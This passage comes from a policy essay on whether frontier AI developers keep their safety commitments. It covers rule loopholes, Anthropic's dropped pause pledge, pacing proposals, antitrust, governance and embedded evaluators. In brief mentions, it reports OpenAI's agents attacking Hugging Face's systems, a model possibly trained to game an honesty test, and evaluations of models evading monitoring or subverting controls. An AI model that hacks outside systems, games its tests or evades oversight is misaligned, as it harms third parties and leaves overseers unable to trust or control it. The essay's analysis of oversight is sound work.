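The graders also have their own opinions and connections. SaferAI ranked G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, third of twelve after helping to write its framework, a connection SaferAI disclosed. The institute's indicators include whether a company's leaders endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, though no company had promised to endorse it. One of the institute's seven experts founded Encode, an advocacy group behind SB 53, and the index also grades companies on how they lobby on safety laws. The institute keeps individual grades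 confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result leaving out a particular grader. Wang and colleagues and SaferAI published a reason for every score, so readers can check their work.

An auditor with access to a company's staff and systems could detect compliance and breaches that the company had kept secret. The leading American developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

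### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that also help them sell their products. All 16 signatories to the White House commitments reported what their models could do, which is similar to advertising. Only five published safety evaluations. Publishing the results takes little effort once a company has run the tests, but the greater drawback for the company is that the results may be bad.

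The expense, embarrassment and delay involved in keeping a promise plausibly explain much of the pattern, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues did not measure these burdens for any promise, so the explanation is untested. Half the signatories scored zero on paying outsiders to report flaws, although this is cheap for a large company. Most companies that needed to mark AI-made images did so, even though it takes substantial engineering. They had a shared technical standard to follow, and six of the eight companies concerned sat on the committee that steers it. A shared standard saves each company from inventing its own method and makes it obvious which companies have not joined.

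The frameworks provide better evidence, because they show what companies left out of a document they had agreed to write. Some omissions may reflect ignorance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is hard to do for a new technology. But appointing a senior executive responsible for risk, or having internal auditors check the work, requires no new science. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for a dedicated risk officer was zero, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing clauses would score 75%. That gap was the widest in any of the four areas. Companies know how to make these commitments, so the more likely explanation is that they do not want to limit their own managers.

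Companies also tend to keep the easier part of a promise. The White House signatories promised to have outsiders test major new models, and the leading developers now do this. But the Future of Life Institute's experts found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, and that OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing ended. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities, although California's SB 53 already requires it to report critical safety incidents to the state.

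The most demanding promise, made in Seoul, is to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe enough. No public score shows whether a company would keep this promise, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their own earlier pledges to pause.

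## Whether safety rules hold under competition

A safety rule binds a company if it makes the company choose something worse for its business than it otherwise would have. Suppose a developer promises two weeks of safety tests before every launch, but its engineers need those two weeks to set up the servers anyway. The company could keep that promise for years without anyone learning whether it would give up anything for safety. The rule would bind the company if the tests overran and it waited for them to finish even though a rival launched first.

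For any real case, an outsider can therefore ask what the rule required, what the company stood to lose by obeying it, what the company did, and how anyone outside the company knows. This test misses some quiet successes. A company may drop a dangerous project at the planning stage because its rules would forbid the result, and outsiders would never hear of it. But a company could also falsely claim such successes, so a government can give little weight to those it cannot check.

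### Two cases of restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

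Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model. It probably also gained, because the programme showed the model to organisations that might later buy it and supported the company's case for regulation. Outsiders can't tell whether the losses exceeded the gains.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found an unclear practical gain in finding software flaws but a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the trend. So Anthropic did not invent the danger. The benefit to defenders has come slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger: 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

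No rule seems to have forced Anthropic's managers to make this decision. At the start of the year, the company's safety framework still listed cyber operations as under assessment. The case is good evidence that these managers will make some sacrifice when a danger is vivid and the delay is short. A government can't rely on this, because they could decide differently next time.

OpenAI's delayed stock market listing is a weaker case, since putting off a share sale does not delay any model. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Later that month he said that OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of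 accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the company was seeking private funding at the same time. Altman was also reportedly holding out for a higher price, though his safety reason may still be sincere.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments, under which the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to the companies' safety policies.

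The policy did constrain Anthropic in May 2025, when it led the company to switch on stronger protections against biological misuse. Those protections cost money to build and run. Anthropic still released the model with them in place, and it never announced a pause under the policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have meant a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building, so everyone who read an ambiguous test result had a reason to conclude that the model was below the threshold. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

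His account is the best argument for the change. When less depends on a test, the people who run it can report the result more freely, so a weaker rule might produce more honest information. But another remedy would have been to keep the promise and have someone with no stake in the launch interpret the results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time a reason that had more to do with competition, saying the company could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". According to Time, the new version promises a delay only if Anthropic's own leaders judge both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition had arguably been met by September, when Karpf described Anthropic as winning.

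The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In Gallagher's summary, they reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave like one that maximises profit. The 2026 revision fits the prediction, although Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which a pure profit-maximiser might have cut too.

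Gallagher reports that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53 defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law can therefore enforce only vague promises, and Anthropic's more detailed ones remain voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework.

### Clauses, exceptions and late reports

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

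The conditions in OpenAI's clause make any weakening of its safeguards more open than a silent change would be, which at least gives officials a chance to react. But OpenAI decides whether it has met most of the conditions. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lead all of them to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

Other companies, and OpenAI itself, have reached a similar result by interpretation. Gallagher describes three releases in which a company's framework appeared to stand in the way of a product:

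| Release | What the framework required | What the company did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released a model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model rated "High" for cybersecurity | Released it with measures that, its own report conceded, might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous and covered only models that can also act alone for long periods |
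| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Pointed to its evaluations of an earlier model | The product ran on that earlier model |

OpenAI's explanation had a further problem. The company had read into its rule a condition that a model be able to act alone for long periods, but said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Google's updated product scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where the earlier model had scored 31.1%. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. This suggested to Gallagher that the updated product had run on a new model all along. Google said it had done additional safety evaluations before the launch.

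xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same test, just under the limit. Perhaps the rule bound this time and the company made the model more honest. It may also have trained the model to do well on that particular test, and a score alone cannot distinguish the two.

Competition has also affected duties that take little work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month with no safety report, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. Writing up tests that a company has already run takes a few days of staff time, but a company in a hurry can put it off until after the launch, when the report is too late to help anyone judge whether the model should be released.

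OpenAI's largest broken promise was probably its July 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Keeping the pledge would have continually taken processors away from training and running products. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because people who knew of it spoke to a reporter.

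### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running attacked the systems of Hugging Face and other outside targets. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The New York Times published a report on OpenAI on 29 September, while Altman was presenting new products at the company's developer conference. According to Basu's summary, the newspaper found that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

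If that account is right, some OpenAI staff saw a danger and warned of it, but the people with the power to act on the warning did not. A government that relies on the company for information is unlikely to learn of a concern that executives have dismissed, because its officials usually hear from those executives.

The pause in training was costly, but it came after the attack, and no outside authority had ordered it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also concerned safeguards against models that act against their developers' intentions. That was a different model, and no evidence shows that stricter safeguards on it would have prevented the incident. But the dispute does show that OpenAI had a rule about this kind of danger and had chosen the narrower reading of it a few months earlier.

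In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted all frontier companies to act as if the incident had happened to them.

### Why one company cannot slow alone

Suppose that two companies, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion. (All the figures are invented.) If they move at the same speed, each takes $10 billion. If one races while the other slows down for safety, the racer takes $15 billion and leaves $5 billion. Each company also expects to lose something from accidents, because a disaster at either one would frighten customers away from both. That expected loss is $1 billion each if both slow, $3 billion if one races and $6 billion if both do. Subtracting it gives these results, in billions of dollars:

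| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 2, B gets 12 |
| A races | A gets 12, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If A expects B to slow, it earns 12 by racing and 9 by slowing. If A expects B to race, it earns 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing earns more either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and earn 4 each, though they would earn 9 each if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

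Given the figures in the table, a penalty of more than $3 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did. If outsiders caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

Alternatively, each company could promise to slow down as long as the other verifiably does the same. Neither could then hope for 12, and the choice would be between 9 each and 4 each. Anthropic made a similar statement in a 2026 essay on AI systems that build their own successors, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Such a promise works only if each side can detect cheating before the cheater has gained much.

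Fear of the losses from racing would not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose the expected loss from both companies racing rose from $6 billion to $9 billion. If B raced, A would earn $1 billion by racing too and $2 billion by slowing, so it would rather slow. But A would still earn the most by racing while B slowed, so each company would wait for the other to slow first.

The table leaves out the public, which would suffer most of the damage from an accident, so the pace that suits both companies may still be too fast for everyone else. It also leaves out time. A company with a six-month lead can lose six weeks and still be ahead, which explains why companies do sometimes slow down a little.

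Appeals to conscience have a poor record against these incentives. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

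### The pacing plan

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

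The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

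The order of the plan's steps makes sense given the dilemma, since nobody can sensibly agree to a limit without a way to check that others are following it. Competition from China also limits how much the plan can achieve. Amodei wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

The leaders of the other three largest developers endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. This was the only specific commitment in the three endorsements, and it concerned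 checking, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing down.

OpenAI's quick response gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei says he thinks the race works through recruiting. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He gives no figures, but OpenAI did face pressure from its staff, where researchers had signed a petition for pacing before Amodei wrote his essay.

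Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that leads in order to set an example also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. He thinks the benefit of the example has to outweigh the harm of the acceleration, and that even Anthropic's standards fall far short of this.

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. A company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal would not show insincerity, but it would be evidence against relying on voluntary restraint.

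### The antitrust problem

Companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. The standard example is an agreement to limit output, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

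Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which an evaluator tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small, because the law targets agreements. A formal agreement would carry the most legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign its own contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

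Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but a plaintiff would use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

Even a court willing to weigh benefits might refuse to count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risk, since that risk falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, whom a promise from the federal government would not bind.

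Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust exemption. As Constantin describes it, the government would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. The exemption would help only in the United States. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and it has since created comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors only where they concern sustainability.

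The endorsements led to a lawsuit in September, when four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Praising the same essay does not necessarily mean that the four executives agreed to do anything. But the suit gives every company a reason to say less in public about slowing down and to make vaguer promises.

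Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss release dates could also use the meetings to protect their prices and market shares. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for safety, but also wants conditions to keep it from covering ordinary collusion.

The companies could avoid most of this antitrust risk by asking for a law instead. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by issuing guidance on which safety arrangements deserve a full weighing of benefits and harms. But Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. A statute with real penalties would also change the figures in the payoff table. An antitrust exemption would only let the companies make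 a promise that each would still gain by breaking.

### What the companies did after endorsing restraint

On 29 September, 17 days after Altman agreed to pace frontier AI development, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord calls for controls and audits but not for a slowdown.

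Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay. It had also trained stronger models that it had not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three of them, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own measure of general capability.

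Anthropic then took several steps that its rivals had not announced by the end of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models, postponed full internal use of one, and delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January. Amodei said delaying the training run freed staff for security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work was not finished by January.

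*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic lost some of its lead because of the delay, this is the best example in this period of restraint that set a company back, and a better one than Mythos Preview because it slowed the next model rather than the sale of a finished one. Still, the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time. The pause in releases matters less for the danger that worries Amodei most, since a model can speed up AI research inside the company whether or not customers can buy it.

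Anthropic addresses that danger by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. METR had found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the wait is far too short, and asks readers to imagine that dangerous models are six generations of Claude away.

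On that assumption, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei recommends for a law, would add up to between 360 and 540 days. Only the longer waits come close to the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei has described the 14 days as a first small step and may lengthen them, but comparing them with the 60 to 90 days gives a fair idea of how much less a company under competition is willing to do alone than its own chief executive thinks necessary.

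### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

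Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

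Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models, figures that companies rarely reveal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR. The models' loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. With a limit set 0.05 below the current level, safety researchers would have had more than two years to reach the milestone if loss had kept falling at the old pace. At the new pace, they would have less than four months.

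Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports these drawbacks and his figures. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability measure and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

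Companies could also change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faults in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

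Kaplan therefore wants companies to track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better targets because they are closer to the actual dangers, but they are harder to measure, and a company would have more room to dispute the results. California chose to measure computing power, and its law, SB 53, begins to apply at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that a single training run for most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. A law that relied on this threshold alone could miss some of the most capable models.

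Each company benefits if officials adopt the measure that restrains its rivals most, so officials should check any measure a company recommends. They cannot do this with OpenAI's published figures, because the company measured loss on text from its own private code and outsiders cannot repeat the test. A government office could solve that part of the problem by keeping a secret collection of text and running every company's models on it.

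## Who can overrule the management

Anthropic's managers decided to delay the company's next training run, and they can also end the delay. A government that relies on such a decision should ask whether anyone else could have forced the managers to make it, or could stop them from reversing it. Directors, shareholders, employees and outside evaluators all have some influence over an AI company's management. How much they have depends on who appoints them, what they see, which decisions they can block and who can abolish their powers.

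### Boards and owners

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both altered this arrangement. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make it do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A company can also give up its benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, once a benefit corporation in Nevada, had done so by May 2024 without announcing the change.

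Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. The company chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees choose their own successors after consulting it. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure, they may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so an early launch does not make them richer. But the trust cannot block a model or give managers orders. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. A release planned for the following week would probably go ahead before that happened. The trustees also do not work at the company, so they might not know that something was wrong.

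Anthropic's seven co-founders own, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, so the other shareholders cannot outvote the management. This protects the managers from investors who want faster launches or more caution. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing the vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

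The trust's power has no end date, but it can change. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, most amendments needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make them without it. If this route is still open and the founders' shares count in the vote, the founders would need a third of everyone else's votes to weaken the trust at a two-thirds threshold, or 70% of them at an 85% threshold. The other shareholders could not reach either threshold without the founders. The trust would therefore be fairly safe from outside investors, but less safe from the managers it is supposed to check. No publicly known dispute between the trustees and the management has tested the trust.

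OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation took about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Special voting rights let the foundation appoint and remove the company's directors regardless of the size of its stake. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt the release of a model. None of the other five companies has disclosed a body above its management with that power.

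The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set further conditions before allowing the change. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance, so they could object if anyone tried to abolish the committee.

The foundation's independence is more doubtful than its powers. At the time of the restructuring, all its directors except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, also sat on the company's board. They included Sam Altman, the chief executive. A committee can act only on dangers it hears about, and executives who dismiss a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Hugging Face incident, may never pass it on.

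Google, Meta and xAI have ordinary corporate control, held by one or two people at each company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes and is both its chairman and its chief executive, so nobody can remove him against his will. Elon Musk held more than three quarters of the votes at SpaceX, xAI's owner, according to filings before the company's stock market listing. Google DeepMind once sought more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about a separate legal structure for the laboratory.

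Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so in theory its managers are the easiest to replace. But its large investors would need a reason to replace them, and when a safety rule delays a profitable product, those investors have a reason to keep managers who ignore it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It was a nonprofit board that controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples.

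Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, had no vote on the board. Over the weekend it offered Altman a new research group and said it would hire colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. The crisis had also put in doubt a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many employees stood to make money from it. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

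The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody successfully disputed that power in court. They lost because the staff and the main investor could rebuild the company elsewhere. A board in that position controls the company's name, contracts and model weights, but it cannot keep the people who would build the next model. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, since its employees hold shares in a company worth well over $1 trillion.

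The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can enforce safety. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes several times. If she is right, the directors were worried about safety because they could not find out how safe the company was.

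OpenAI's staff might not always side with the chief executive as most did in the 2023 crisis. The directors never gave them evidence they could weigh, and many might have stayed with a board that published a failed safety test. The committee that OpenAI has had since 2025 could also halt one release, a much smaller step than dismissing a popular founder, without starting a fight over who runs the company.

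### Staff

Employees know far more about the models than directors do and are hard to replace. Their simplest protest is to leave. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with its direction. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that he had found it hard to let values govern what people there did.

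When someone resigns, officials can infer that something may be wrong, but they seldom learn what it is because confidentiality agreements still bind people who leave. The company also loses the person most likely to object next time.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the restriction existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused and expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such provisions. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most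 of them from the restriction.

Anthropic had also used such clauses, though, as far as anyone has shown, on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements contained them and said the people who had signed were free to speak.

In the years before the dispute, some former OpenAI employees stayed silent because speaking would have cost them a lot of money, and officials could have mistaken their silence for contentment. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

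California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

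These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. For the protections to apply, the danger must also exceed a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who had predicted the break-in at Hugging Face would have had trouble meeting that standard, since the incident did far less harm. The employee would have been safer alleging that OpenAI had not followed its own published framework.

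Federal law protects whistleblowers mainly where money is involved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's employees since November. A false public statement about safety might count as such fraud if investors relied on it. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI workers who report serious dangers, even if the conduct they report is legal.

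### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator can look for problems without waiting for an employee to risk a career by reporting them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

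Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that.

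| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
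| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

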